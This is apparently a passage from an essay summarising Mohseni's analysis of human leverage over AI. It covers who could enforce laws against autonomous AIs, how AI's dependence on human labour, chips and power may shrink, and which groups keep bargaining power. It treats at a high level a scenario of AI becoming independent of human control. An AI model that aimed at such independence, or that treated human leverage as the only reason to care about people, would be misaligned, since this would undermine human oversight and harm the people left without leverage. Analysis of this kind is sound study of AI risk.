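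The last objection is that laws could protect people whatever AIs wanted. Mohseni replies that if AIs remain tools, the stronger party is whoever controls them, and everyone else depends on how much those people care. If AIs act for themselves, somebody must enforce the law against them. The enforcer could be another AI, which would have to care about people, or a limit built into the AI itself, which would also be a kind of care. New Zealand's Lands case, which succeeded because the government was willing to obey its own judges, fits this argument fairly well.

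### What AI still needs from people

If everyone stopped work tomorrow, data centres would soon run out of power and spare parts, so θ must be close to zero in late 2026. Salib and Goldstein wrote this year that people are far better than AIs at most tasks that involve handling complicated physical objects, such as folding laundry. They don't expect this gap to last very long, and it may already be smaller than they suggest, because the robot demonstrations they cite date from 2022 and 2024.

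Mohseni thinks AI's dependence on humans would end with AI that can do all human work and robots that can build and supply computers without human help. He recommends tracking not only how capable AI is but also how much of the labour, chips and power it needs still comes from humans, though he doesn't estimate this share.

Even today, most people have little individual leverage. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, the groups will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Only a group that controls something scarce, such as advanced chips, can demand more. In one of his calculations, such a small group stays better off than before AI until AI is nearly independent, even if AI cares nothing for it. Everyone else needs AI to care about them much earlier, or needs that group to share its earnings.
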